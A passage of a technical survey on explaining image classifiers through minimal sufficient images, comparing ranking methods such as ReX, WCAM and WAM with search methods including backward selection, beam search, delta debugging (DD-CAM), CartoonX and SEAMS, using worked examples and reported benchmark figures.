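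The factor h_i in the path-integrated formula probably accounts for part of this difference. Coarse coefficients tend to be large in photographs, so they get high values even where the slopes are modest. A test with random weights is consistent with this. Kasmi and colleagues randomized the layers of a trained ResNet-18 one after another and compared the new rankings with the original ones on 1,000 pictures. Both rankings changed markedly, as they should if they reflect what the network has learned, but the path-integrated one changed less. They attribute the smaller change to a preference for coarse scales that even untrained networks have. The factor h_i would have a similar effect, because it depends on the picture and not on the network. Some of the importance that the path-integrated form gives to coarse scales may therefore have little to do with training.

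Neither form tests a picture with only some of its components. The smoothed form stays close to the full picture. The path-integrated form starts from black, but because the wavelet transform is linear, R(αh) is the original picture with every pixel multiplied by α. The whole scene brightens together, so the fox is never visible without the snow. A gradient ranking is therefore an indirect guide to which components would be enough on their own.

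The four-component example shows how the forms differ. Let a, b, c and d be the strengths of the components, from 0 to 1, and let the score be (a + b − ab)(c + d − cd), which matches the rule whenever each component is fully present or absent. The slope for A is (1 − b)(c + d − cd), which is zero in the full picture because b is 1. The other three slopes are also zero, so the basic gradient gives all four components an importance of zero. Smoothing does not help, because noise centred on zero moves b above and below 1 equally and the slopes cancel out. Along the path from black, the slope is (1 − α)(2α − α²). The area under it is 1/4, so the path-integrated form gives each component 1/4, and the four values add up to the full score of 1.

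### Responsibility in ReX

ReX ranks pixels by their responsibility. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) define a pixel's responsibility as 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest irreducible set that contains it. An irreducible set is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. A pixel that belongs to no such set has a responsibility of 0. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives two simple cases for image parts. A part that is sufficient by itself has a responsibility of 1, and if the smallest sufficient group contains five parts, each has a responsibility of 1/5.

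Under this definition, a component can have zero importance even when its Sobol index is positive. In the earlier peacock example, the head, the tail or both together added 0.6 to the score, the grass added 0.2, and the label required 0.5. The head and the tail each have a responsibility of 1, while the grass has 0 because no irreducible set contains it. If random masks keep each part half the time, the grass has a total Sobol index of about 0.13, since it changes the score even though it never decides the label. The head and the tail have about 0.58 each.

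Calculating exact responsibilities would mean checking every subset of the pixels. Kelly and colleagues note that even putting the pixels in order by exact responsibility is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case. ReX instead scores the four rectangular blocks of its random split, using the 14 combinations that keep one, two or three of them. If two rectangles are enough only together, each gets a responsibility of 1/2. (The pseudocode in the paper by Chockler and colleagues uses a formula based on the number of masked parts, which would give these rectangles the same value as one that is enough alone. Their definition and their examples both distinguish the two cases.)

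When two rectangles preserve the classifier's prediction only together, ReX divides one while keeping the other intact, then does the reverse. It stops dividing when a piece has fewer than ten pixels or when all the pieces of a rectangle have equal responsibility. It then splits each final piece's responsibility equally among its pixels.

If an object sits in the centre, all four rectangles may contain an equally important part of it. ReX then cannot rank them, so it starts again with another cut. Averaging over many random cuts also makes the map less dependent on where any one border falls.

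The search assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles, which lets ReX ignore most of the picture after the first few tests. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail if an important pixel is surrounded by unimportant ones, especially in a picture altered to fool the classifier, but report that they don't see this in practice. In the worst case, the number of classifier runs grows in proportion to 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of parts in each cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting cuts. But Kelly and Chockler's runs with a ResNet50 took about six seconds per picture on average, including the time spent finding complete sets.

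Chockler and colleagues illustrate the process with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person in the middle. After one starting cut, the responsibility map is crude. More cuts reveal a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 cuts the strongest peak is around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone is enough for the label "bus". ReX also found a set based on the front tyre, but that set included a tiny rectangle from the rear tyre, which suggests that the front tyre is not quite enough by itself.

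### What one number per component leaves out

A map with two peaks, like the one for the bus, could mean that the classifier needs both tyres or that either will do. The numbers do not distinguish the two cases. The four-component example shows why a better formula would not solve the problem:

| Ranking | Value for each of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 1/7 |
| Total Sobol index | 8/21 |
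| Gradient at the full picture, basic or smoothed | 0 |
| Path-integrated gradient | 1/4 |
| ReX responsibility | 1/2 |

Every method produces a four-way tie, and so would any other method that judged the components only by their effect on the classifier, because all four play the same role. Swapping A with B leaves the rule unchanged, and so does swapping the pair A and B with the pair C and D. The pairs do differ, since A and C together restore the label and A and B do not, but this can only be found by testing components together.

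Duplicates can also distort a ranking that has no ties. Suppose the label requires C and at least one of three interchangeable components. With masks that keep each component half the time, C's total Sobol index is seven times that of each interchangeable component, although the label requires one of those three just as much as it requires C. Grass, water and other background textures often repeat across many cells, so Sobol indices may rank each cell low even when the classifier needs some of the texture. Responsibility avoids this problem here because it gives 1/2 to C and to each of the three duplicates, which all belong to sufficient pairs.

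A high importance score does not guarantee that a component helps in every combination. In the ladybug photograph that Kelly and Chockler studied, adding a few pixels to a sufficient set changed the classifier's prediction to "eft". Importance scores can miss harmful combinations like this because they average over many combinations or, in ReX, use the smallest successful one.

This matters more when a picture contains more duplicates. Kelly and colleagues, who used ReX's ranking on brain scans and skin lesions in 2026, report that none of the pictures in their datasets had more than one sufficient explanation. The bus and peacock pictures each had more than one, so for everyday photographs it is better to treat a ranking as a first guess about which components to restore together.

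## Adding components until the label returns

A ranking is a guess about which components the classifier needs. To turn it into a minimal image, a researcher restores the components one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the classifier after each addition:

1. Set every component to the baseline, rebuild the picture and classify it. If it already gets the target label, stop with the empty set.
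2. Take the highest-ranked component that is still at the baseline and restore its original value.
3. Rebuild the picture. For wavelet coefficients, this means inverting the transform. Pixels and segments need no conversion.
4. Run the classifier on the rebuilt picture.
5. If it gets the target label, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Chockler and colleagues use this loop in ReX, with pixels as components, and credit it to a 2020 paper by Youcheng Sun and colleagues. Kasmi and colleagues apply the same idea to WCAM's wavelet cells. The pseudocode for ReX omits the test in step 1, so it returns at least one pixel even if the blank picture already gets the label. By Chockler and colleagues' definition, it should return the empty set in that case.

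If the target is the classifier's own prediction for the full picture, the loop always ends, because the last step restores that picture. With WCAM's 784 cells, the loop runs the classifier at most 785 times, compared with 6,288 times for WCAM to rank the cells. With 50,176 pixels, the limit is much higher, but the loop usually stops early. When Kelly and Chockler ran ReX on three networks and three datasets, its sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the picture.

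When the label returns, the researcher records the number of components restored, the classifier's score for the label and the rebuilt image. To interpret these results, readers also need to know the type of component, the baseline and the label's score on the full picture.

### When to stop

Step 5 requires only that the target label score higher than every other class, so its score when the process stops can be very low. The washbasin set scored 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full photograph. Kelly and colleagues warn that ReX's sufficient sets "may sometimes have very low model confidence", and they leave open whether the results lose credibility below some confidence level. But they also found that some types of network still have very high confidence on very small sets.

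Stricter rules are possible, and they can give very different answers. In this invented run, a picture has eight components and a full score of 0.60 for the target label:

| Components restored | Score for the target label | Highest score of any other label | Target label returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | No |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | No |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.30 | No |
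| 5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Yes |

The basic rule stops at two components. A rule that requires 90% of the original score, or 0.54, stops at seven, and one that requires a fixed confidence of 0.9 never stops. If the label must also stay the same through the next two additions, the answer is five components.

A fixed confidence threshold sets the same standard for every picture, which helps when comparing classifiers. However, many correctly labelled pictures never reach 0.9. ResNet50 gives the full ladybug photograph a confidence of only 0.46. The researcher has to leave such pictures out, so the results describe only the classifier's confident predictions. Raising the threshold to 0.99 excludes still more pictures, and the minimal images for the rest can only stay the same size or grow.

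A threshold set as a share of the original score adapts to each picture. Kelly and Chockler multiply the full picture's confidence by a chosen number δ and require the restored pixels to score at least that much. At δ = 0.9, the washbasin set would need a confidence of 0.54, so the set with 0.04 would fail.

They also require the original label, because keeping a share of the original confidence does not guarantee that the label stays first among the classes. SAG, an explanation tool that builds sufficient sets from square patches, requires only such a share. Kelly and colleagues object that this threshold can be arbitrarily low and that the label may not rank first. Even a high share may not be enough if the classifier was unsure to begin with, since only a score above 0.5 guarantees first place. For a picture with a confidence of 0.6, the share would have to exceed five sixths. In one of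 Kelly and Chockler's examples, the network MobileNet mislabels a picture as "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, so even the full original score would not guarantee first place.

Stability is harder to test. The strictest version requires the label to stay the same whichever other parts of the picture are restored. Kelly and Chockler define such sets. If a set keeps k of K components, there are 2^(K − k) combinations to check. They prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so, like exact responsibility, it has no known algorithm that is fast in every case. Testing the next few components in the ranking takes little compute, but it restores components in only one order. It would miss the pixels that change the ladybug's label to "eft" if they ranked below the components tested.

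Kelly and Chockler's measurements show that the share of a picture a classifier needs depends heavily on the stopping rule. With ReX's ranking, regaining the label took about 4% of the picture on average. The average rose to about 53% when they also required that the pixels alone match the original confidence to four decimal places and that removing them from the full picture change the label.

### Why the first sufficient image may not be minimal

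In the four-component peacock picture, the label requires the head (A) or the neck (B), together with one of the two tail patches (C or D). All four components tie in the ranking. Suppose the method breaks the tie alphabetically:

| Components restored | Label returned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No tail patch |
| A, B | No | Still no tail patch |
| A, B, C | Yes | Head, neck and one tail patch |

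The loop stops at three components, although A and C would have been enough, because it restores B before C and doesn't check afterward whether B is still needed. Only the last component added is certain to be necessary to the set, because the picture without it did not produce the original label at the previous step.

A removal pass fixes this. Starting from the sufficient set, the researcher returns one component at a time to the baseline, lowest-ranked first, and restores it only if the label disappears. The pass can skip C, the last addition. Removing B leaves A and C, which keep the label, so B stays out. Removing A as well leaves only C, which loses the label, so A goes back in and the result is A and C. If the pass had tried A first, it would have ended with B and C, which are also enough.

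In a real classifier, removing one component can make it possible to remove another, so the pass has to repeat until no single component can be removed without losing the label. The result is then 1-minimal. It may still be reducible, because removing two components together might keep the label even though removing either one alone loses it. Other search methods offer stronger guarantees.

For an average ReX set of 2,173 pixels, one removal pass would take about as many runs as the adding loop. In the worst case, each pass would remove only one pixel, and the total would be about 2.4 million runs. The pseudocode for ReX has no removal pass. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that its sets might not be minimal but call them "very close to minimal on real images". Their evidence is that the sets average 3% to 5% of the picture, less than with any other black-box tool they tested. This comparison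 does not measure how far the sets are from minimal.

They also argue that reducing sets this small any further isn't useful. That may be true for someone who only wants to see roughly where the evidence is, but it is less convincing for someone auditing a classifier, who might mistake an unnecessary component for one the classifier needs.

The cat image has this problem. Kasmi and colleagues conclude that the classifier needs the fine detail around the cat's eyes because the minimal image contains it. They describe no removal pass, so some or all of that detail could, like component B, have been restored because it ranked high and kept because nobody tested the picture without it. Their observation that the classifier keeps its label without the background doesn't have this problem, because they ran the classifier on a picture with the background hidden.

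A better ranking leaves fewer unneeded pixels in the set. Kelly and Chockler ran the adding loop with rankings from three tools. ReX's sets were the smallest, averaging 2,173 pixels, while LIME's averaged 7,037, or about 14% of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score to estimate how much a late layer's activity at each location contributes to the label. Its sets took up 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,465, about 61% of the picture, on the transformer Swin-T. When the sets also had to be necessary and match the original confidence, all three tools needed between 53% and 59% of the picture. The ranking therefore matters most under the basic stopping rule, which lets the loop end early.

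### Why the label can come and go

In the invented run, the label returns at two components, disappears at three and comes back at five. The target's score rises throughout, but another class gains more from the third and fourth components and overtakes it. In a real photograph, those components might be a patch of leaf that raises another insect's score, or a border between restored and blank areas that resembles part of another object.

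Adding a component can also lower the target's score, which drops from 0.72 to 0.60 at the last step of the run. Similarly, the confidence for the washbasin is higher with some pixels missing than in the full photograph. With a real classifier, the ladybug photograph's label appears, changes to "eft", and then returns.

Here, a classifier is monotonic if adding more of the original picture to a sufficient set never changes the label. With such a classifier, one removal pass would always produce an irreducible set. Kelly and Chockler use the ladybug to show that image classifiers aren't monotonic.

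A binary search takes fewer runs than testing every step, but it can miss the first sufficient image because the label may return and then disappear again as more components are added. The search starts by restoring the first half of the ranking. If the label returns, it looks for the stopping point in that half, and if not, in the second. It then keeps halving the remaining range, which takes about 10 runs for 784 cells and 16 for 50,176 pixels.

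In the invented run, the search tests four components first and doesn't get the label, so it rules out four or fewer. It then tests six and five, gets the label both times, and returns five. That picture has more than twice as many components as the first sufficient image, but nothing in the result looks wrong, because the picture is sufficient and removing its last component would lose the label. If the search misses an early return of the label for one classifier but not for another, the second may seem to need much less of the picture.

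Restoring components in batches carries the same risk to a lesser degree. With batches of four, the run would miss that the label returns at two components and would stop at eight. Testing every step is practical for WCAM, where it adds at most an eighth to the computation needed for the ranking. For pixels, a researcher can use a binary search to find some sufficient set quickly and then shrink it with a removal pass.

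### The minimal image as one point on the insertion curve

If the researcher ignores the stopping rule and restores everything, the target's scores form the insertion curve. Its horizontal axis is the share of components restored, and its vertical axis is the score. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced the curve in their 2018 paper on RISE as a way to test rankings. A good ranking should make the score rise early, which leaves a large area under the curve. This area is the insertion score:

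Insertion = Σ_k f(x_{S_k}) · Δ_k

S_k is the set of components restored by step k, and Δ_k is the share of all components added at that step. In the invented run, each Δ_k is 1/8 and the insertion score is 2.68 / 8 = 0.335.

The minimal image corresponds to the point on this curve where a quarter of the components have been restored and the score is 0.09. The curve alone isn't enough to identify this point, because it doesn't show the scores of the other classes.

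A larger area does not guarantee a smaller minimal image either. Suppose that under another ranking of the same picture, the target scores zero and the label is absent for the first three steps, then the target scores 0.60 from the fourth step on. This ranking has an area of 0.375, larger than the earlier ranking's 0.335, but its minimal image has four components instead of two.

The area also depends on the classifier's confidence in the full picture, so Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the full picture's score. The normalized area can exceed 1 because some partial pictures score higher than the full one.

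The deletion score instead starts from the full picture, sets the components to the baseline in order of importance, and measures the area under the falling curve. A low value is good. Kasmi and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the difference faithfulness.

The two scores can favour different rankings. In the four-component example, where a picture scores 1 if it gets the label and 0 if it does not, two orders give these results:

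| Order | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness | Size of first sufficient image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |

Removing A and B first destroys the label quickly because each is the other's only substitute. Restoring A and C first brings it back quickly. The order starting with A and B scores better on deletion, and the order starting with A and C scores better on insertion. Both score equally on faithfulness, even though only the second leads directly to a smallest set. Insertion is therefore the more relevant score for finding minimal images. Chockler and colleagues go further and argue that a low deletion score reflects the quality of the model on particular types of images, not the quality of an explanation.

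### Results for WCAM

Kasmi and colleagues tested WCAM on 100 pictures from the ImageNet validation set, with zero as the baseline. They also tested a spatial version, which adds up each location's importance across all scales to rank parts of the picture. RISE is the natural comparison because it also needs only the classifier's output. It ranks pixels by covering random parts of the picture.

| Network | WCAM insertion | Spatial WCAM insertion | RISE insertion | WCAM deletion | Spatial WCAM deletion | RISE deletion |
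|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.150 | 0.331 | 0.460 | 0.107 | 0.178 | 0.105 |
| ResNet50 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.017 | 0.221 | 0.143 |
| MobileNet | 0.161 | 0.326 | 0.457 | 0.098 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| EfficientNet | 0.737 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.020 | 0.185 | 0.114 |

Kasmi and colleagues call WCAM competitive on insertion and state of the art on deletion. On EfficientNet, it is well ahead on both. But on VGG16 and MobileNet, its insertion scores are about a third of RISE's, and its deletion scores are slightly worse. Integrated gradients, the pixel counterpart of WAM's path-integrated form, has much lower deletion scores on those two networks, 0.041 and 0.045. They do not explain why the results differ across these networks. On networks like VGG16 and MobileNet, the adding loop may well restore many cells before the label returns.

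The very low deletion scores for ResNet50 and EfficientNet may be due more to the wavelet transform than to the ranking. If a ranking puts the approximation coefficients first, deletion blacks out everything except some outlines after 6.25% of the steps. The deletion score would then be close to zero whatever the picture showed. On insertion, the same ranking would restore a blurred copy of the entire scene just as early. Some networks may recognise blurred scenes much better than others, which could explain part of the split.

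A difference in insertion scores between a wavelet method and a pixel method is hard to attribute to the ranking alone. The spatial version of WCAM starts from the same importance values as WCAM, but its insertion score is less than half of WCAM's on EfficientNet and more than double on VGG16. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the components, because summing over scales discards some information and so changes the ranking too.

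A fairer test would include a wavelet ranking that ignores the classifier and restores coarse coefficients before fine ones. If WCAM barely beat that ranking, most of its advantage would come from using wavelet components rather than from how it ranks them. Kasmi and colleagues' comparison has no such control, and neither does their later evaluation of WAM.

### Results for WAM

Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures, again with zero as the baseline. The table compares WAM's smoothed and path-integrated forms with the best score among six pixel-based methods on each network.

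| Network | Smoothed WAM insertion | Path-integrated WAM insertion | Best other insertion | Smoothed WAM deletion | Path-integrated WAM deletion | Best other deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.557 | 0.422 | 0.452 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.606 | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.272 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| EfficientNet | 0.447 | 0.419 | 0.364 | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.113 |
| DeiT | 0.546 | 0.492 | 0.352 | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.092 |

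They write that WAM systematically outperforms the other methods on both measures, but neither form does so alone. The smoothed form has the best insertion score on every network, and the path-integrated form has the best deletion score. This makes the smoothed form the better candidate for building minimal images. (The main text of the paper swaps the two forms' insertion scores for EfficientNet. The figures here, from the appendix, match the reported faithfulness.)

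Some of the pixel methods did surprisingly badly in this evaluation. Integrated gradients had a faithfulness of 0.000 on both ResNet-18 and EfficientNet. A random ranking would get about the same, since restoring a random tenth of the pixels leaves the same kind of picture as removing a random nine tenths. Integrated gradients did better in the WCAM evaluation, with a difference of 0.099 on ResNet50 and 0.078 on EfficientNet. The two evaluations used different software and at least partly different networks, so neither result is necessarily wrong, but WAM's lead over integrated gradients may be inflated.

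WAM also loses its lead on a third measure, µ-fidelity, which tests whether removing random groups of components lowers the score more when the groups have more total importance. Averaged over the four networks, the smoothed form gets 0.213 and the path-integrated form 0.171, while integrated gradients on pixels gets 0.228. This measure also depends on the choice of components, so it doesn't settle which ranking is better.

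The WCAM and WAM scores are not directly comparable, even though both methods use wavelets, because WCAM restores cells of 64 coefficients while WAM ranks individual coefficients, and the evaluations used different numbers of pictures. On EfficientNet, WCAM's insertion score of 0.737 is far above the smoothed WAM's 0.447, but only a test with the same network, pictures and components could show whether WCAM's ranking is better.

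## Finding smaller sufficient sets

Restoring components in a fixed order can leave unneeded ones in the minimal image. Other methods revise the order as they go or search over whole masks. Their guarantees depend on the kind of minimality they aim for.

### Three kinds of minimality

A sufficient set is 1-minimal if removing any single component changes the predicted label. It is irreducible if none of its strict subsets is sufficient, and smallest if no sufficient set in the picture has fewer components.

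Suppose a picture's components have weights A = 2, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 1, and the classifier gives the label when the visible components' weights total at least 4. The set {A, C, D} totals exactly 4 and all its strict subsets fall short, so it is irreducible. But {A, B} also totals 4, with only two components. A removal pass that starts from the full picture and tries removing B first ends with {A, C, D}, with no indication that a smaller set exists.

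Suppose a picture has three components, and the classifier gives the label only for {A} and {A, B, C}. Removing any one component from {A, B, C} loses the label, so the set is 1-minimal. It is not irreducible, because {A} is sufficient alone. This can happen only if the classifier is not monotonic, as in the ladybug photograph. If a monotonic classifier gave the label for {A}, it would also give it for {A, B}, so removing C from {A, B, C} would not lose the label.

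The cost of checking each kind differs enormously. Take a sufficient set of 20 of WCAM's 784 cells:

| Claim | Classifier runs to check it | Runs if the classifier is monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| The set is 1-minimal | 20 | 20 |
| The set is irreducible | Up to 1,048,575 | 20 |
| The set is a smallest set | More than 10^37 | More than 10^37 |

The first row needs one run per removed cell. The second covers every strict subset of the 20 cells, and the third covers sets of 19 cells from anywhere in the picture.

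Repeated removal passes always reach a 1-minimal set, taking at most 307,720 classifier runs for 784 cells. Any method that uses only the classifier's output needs exponentially many runs in the worst case to find an irreducible set. For example, the classifier might give the label only for the whole picture and one other set, and a search might have to try almost every set before finding that one.

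Smallest sets are hard to find even with a monotonic classifier. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem NP-hard, citing the 2002 paper on which it bases its search. Some cases are easy, such as the example with weights, where restoring the heaviest components first gives {A, B}, a smallest set. This method works whenever the components contribute separately, none counts against the label, and the label depends on a single threshold. Real classifiers usually violate all three conditions.

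### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues find their sufficient input subsets by working backwards from the full picture:

1. Mask each remaining component in turn and run the classifier each time.
2. Permanently remove the component whose absence leaves the highest score.
3. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order of removal.
4. Start from the blank baseline and restore the components in reverse order, last removed first, until the score reaches the threshold τ.

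This order depends on which components have already been removed, unlike a fixed ranking. In the four-component peacock picture, the label requires at least one of A and B, and at least one of C and D. At first, removing any single component preserves the label, so the method breaks the tie alphabetically and removes A. B is now essential, so the method removes C next, which leaves B and D. Restoring those two brings back the label, whereas the alphabetical ranking needed three components.

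The result is always 1-minimal with respect to τ. Suppose step 4 stops at a set S. At some point in the removal phase, exactly the components in S remained, and the method then removed the one whose absence left the highest score. That score was below τ, or step 4 would have stopped one component earlier. No other single removal from S leaves a higher score, so removing any one component from S brings the score below τ.

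Backward selection can also find small sets that a plain removal pass misses, because it keeps removing components after the label has disappeared. In the picture where only {A} and {A, B, C} are sufficient, a removal pass stops at three components. Backward selection continues down to one and, unless it discards A first, finds {A} when it adds components back.

The removal procedure does not always find a smallest sufficient set. Suppose {A, B} and {C, D, E} are each sufficient. The first part removed can come from either set without changing the label. If the tie-break removes A, the procedure ends with {C, D, E}.

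Ties can also create false patterns in real results. Carter, Jain and colleagues used backward selection on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the top 5% of pixels in each picture. For one network, ResNet20, these pixels clustered along the bottom border. The researchers traced the cluster to how the search broke ties, so it was not evidence that the network relied on the border.

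The number of runs grows with the square of the number of components. Removing p components one at a time takes p(p + 1)/2 runs, which is 524,800 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 1,024 pixels and would be about 1.26 billion for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

To handle ImageNet, Carter, Jain and colleagues introduced Batched Gradient SIS. It replaces the separate trials in step 1 with one backward pass through the network, which estimates how much the score depends on each pixel's mask value. The method removes k pixels after each pass, so it needs about p/k passes. With k = 100, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 500 passes.

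The final set is still sufficient, because the method restores pixels until the score reaches τ, but Carter, Jain and colleagues note that it may be larger than the set from the original search. It is also no longer guaranteed to be 1-minimal, because the gradient only estimates the effect of removing a pixel and the method doesn't test the k pixels of a batch separately.

### Several sets from one picture

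When a picture contains more than one sufficient set, showing only one can mislead. Carter, Mueller and colleagues therefore mask each set they find and search the rest of the picture, repeating this until the rest no longer reaches τ. The sets they collect never overlap, so in the peacock picture they find {B, D} and then {A, C}, but miss {A, D} and {B, C}.

Beam search, a general search technique from computer science, can find overlapping sets. It builds many sets in parallel but keeps only the most promising:

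1. Start with the empty set and choose a beam width w.
2. Extend every set in the beam by each component it lacks, and run the classifier on each new set.
3. Put aside the sets that are sufficient.
4. Keep the w highest-scoring sets among the rest and return to step 2.

With a width of 4, the search tests all four single components of the peacock picture and finds none sufficient. It then tests the six pairs and finds all four sufficient pairs, for a total of ten runs. If a picture has K components and the search stops at sets of size s, a search of width w takes at most about w × K × s runs. For a picture cut into 49 blocks, with a width of 5 and sets of up to 10 blocks, that limit is 2,450 runs. For 50,176 pixels, with the same width and sets of up to 2,000 pixels, it is about 500 million.

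Every set that beam search returns is sufficient, but it may be neither 1-minimal nor smallest. The search discards most partial sets, so it can miss a pair of components that score poorly alone but well together. A wider beam reduces this risk but increases computation proportionally. A removal pass on each returned set makes it 1-minimal, though two sets may then shrink to the same one.

With several sets, a researcher can check whether a component appears in all of them. If a patch of grass is in one set but not in another, the classifier can produce the label without the grass. If the grass is in every set found, the classifier may still not need it, because the search could have missed a set without it.

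### Delta debugging

Programmers use delta debugging to shrink an input that crashes a program. The method cuts the input into chunks, discards any chunk the program still crashes without, and tries smaller chunks when it can't discard any more. In DD-CAM, Khadka and colleagues apply the same procedure to image classifiers, preserving the predicted label instead of the crash.

Their example has eight units, of which the label requires only 2 and 4:

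| Units left | Groups masked, with the effect on the label | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1–4: lost; 5–8: kept | Discard 5–8 |
| 1 to 4 | 1–2: lost; 3–4: lost | Use smaller groups |
| 1 to 4 | 1: kept | Discard 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2–3: lost; 4: lost | Use smaller groups |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2: lost; 3: kept | Discard 3 |
| 2, 4 | 2: lost; 4: lost | Stop |

This takes 11 runs. Removing units one at a time would take eight, plus two more to confirm the result, so delta debugging saves no runs here. It saves runs when a large set contains few necessary units. If the label depended on one unit out of 1,024, delta debugging could discard half of the remaining units with every one or two runs and finish after about 20. Khadka and colleagues put the number of runs for M units at about M log M in favourable cases and M² in the worst.

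The search stops only when removing any single component would lose the label, so its result is 1-minimal, but that result can still contain smaller sufficient sets. The original software version also tests each chunk by itself, whereas DD-CAM's algorithm tests only what is left after masking a chunk. In the picture where {A} and {A, B, C} are the only sufficient sets, DD-CAM would return all three components, although testing A alone would have found the smaller set.

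DD-CAM removes units of the classifier's internal representation rather than pixels. In convolutional networks, these units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where a learned pattern occurs in the picture. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In these models, DD-CAM removes patch tokens just before the last transformer block. In both cases, it removes a unit by setting its values to zero.

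Khadka and colleagues argue that zero is a more natural baseline inside the network than in a picture, because inside the network it means that a pattern is absent. But by that stage the network has already processed the whole picture, so a feature map or token that lies over the fox can carry information from the snow around it. DD-CAM also always keeps the transformer's class token, which the network uses to predict the label. This token has gathered information from every patch in the earlier blocks, so the selected patch tokens are sufficient only together with a summary of the full picture.

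In networks such as ResNet-50, the last layer adds up the contributions of the feature maps, so Khadka and colleagues treat the maps as independent and test each one only once. They say this reduces the worst case to M runs and still gives a 1-minimal set.

That guarantee fails if some maps count against the label. Suppose the label needs a total of at least 4, and three maps contribute 1, −3 and 6, which add up to 4. Masking the first map leaves 3, so the method keeps it. Masking the second leaves 7, so the method discards it. Masking the third would then leave only 1, so the method keeps it. The result contains the first and third maps, but the third alone contributes 6, which is enough, so a second pass would remove the first. Although the contributions are independent, whether a map can be removed depends on which others are present.

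Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven related heatmap methods by turning each selected set into a heatmap and testing eight networks on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. One measure was the average loss of confidence when the network is given only what the heatmap highlights. On networks with an additive last layer, the loss was 0.139 for DD-CAM and 0.151 for the best alternative. On the three VGG networks, which have several layers after the feature maps, it was 0.161 against 0.168, and on vision transformers 0.083 against 0.138. DD-CAM's advantage is therefore small for convolutional networks and larger for transformers. These figures measure the quality of the heatmaps, not the size of the sets of units.

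Khadka and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 1,000 chest X-rays. DD-CAM's overlap with the boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the best alternative, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is a weaker test of a minimal set, because the set doesn't have to cover a whole lesion if part of it is enough for the label.

### Optimising the whole mask at once

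Testing hundreds of thousands of possible removals one by one is slow. Mask optimisation instead adjusts all the mask's entries at once. Rate-distortion explanation, the framework behind CartoonX, takes its terms from data compression, where the rate is the amount of information kept and the distortion is the error caused by discarding the rest. For an image classifier, the distortion is the change in its output.

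For components h, a mask s and random replacement values v, the expected distortion is

D(s) = E_v [ d( Φ(x), Φ(R(s · h + (1 − s) · v)) ) ]

Φ is the classifier's output and R turns the components back into pixels. The function d measures the difference between two outputs, for example by the squared change in the label's score. The ideal mask minimises D(s) while keeping at most ℓ components.

Unlike the search for a sufficient set, this method fixes the size ℓ first and then minimizes the change in output. If ℓ is too low, even the best mask may not preserve the label. Averaging over the replacement values v can also hide individual replacements that change the label.

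Kolek and colleagues, citing earlier work on the framework, say that nobody can compute the ideal mask efficiently for inputs of realistic size. They therefore let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1 and minimise

D(s) + λ · Σ s_i

λ sets the penalty for keeping a component. Because s can now change gradually, gradient descent can improve the whole mask in small steps.

The simplification has a side effect. Suppose removing a component lowers the score by w, and keeping it at strength s lowers it by w(1 − s). With squared distortion, the optimiser minimises w²(1 − s)² + λs, so the best strength is

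s = 1 − λ / (2w²)

or zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.1, a component with w = 0.5 stays at 80% strength and one with w = 0.2 disappears. The penalty therefore weakens even the components it retains. To get a true sufficient set from such a mask, a researcher has to round the entries to 0 or 1 and run the classifier again.

CartoonX applies this method to wavelet coefficients. It starts with every mask entry at 1 and takes 2,000 steps. At each step, it fills the masked part of 64 copies with random noise matched to the picture's coefficients at each scale, measures the average distortion, and adjusts the mask. One explanation therefore uses 128,000 altered pictures. Kolek and colleagues report that CartoonX takes 45 seconds with 16 copies per step, compared with 34 seconds for the same method on pixels and half a second for integrated gradients.

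During its search, CartoonX never runs the classifier on the image it finally displays. To make that image, Kolek and colleagues apply the mask to a greyscale version of the picture and set the removed coefficients to zero, whereas the search uses colour and replaces those coefficients with random noise. They describe the displayed image as sufficient to retain the decision, but low distortion during the search does not guarantee this. Confirming it would require running the classifier on the displayed image.

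### SEAMS

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a more recent method that optimises masks over individual pixels. It can preserve a class probability or one of the network's internal representations. SEAMS minimises the squared difference between the original output and the output for the masked picture, plus a penalty on α, a budget that limits the average mask value.

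To enforce the budget, SEAMS gives each pixel a positive number, scales the numbers so their average is α, and caps them at 1. Raising one pixel's number therefore lowers the mask values of the others. Trędowicz and colleagues report that most mask values end up close to 0 or 1 without rounding during the search.

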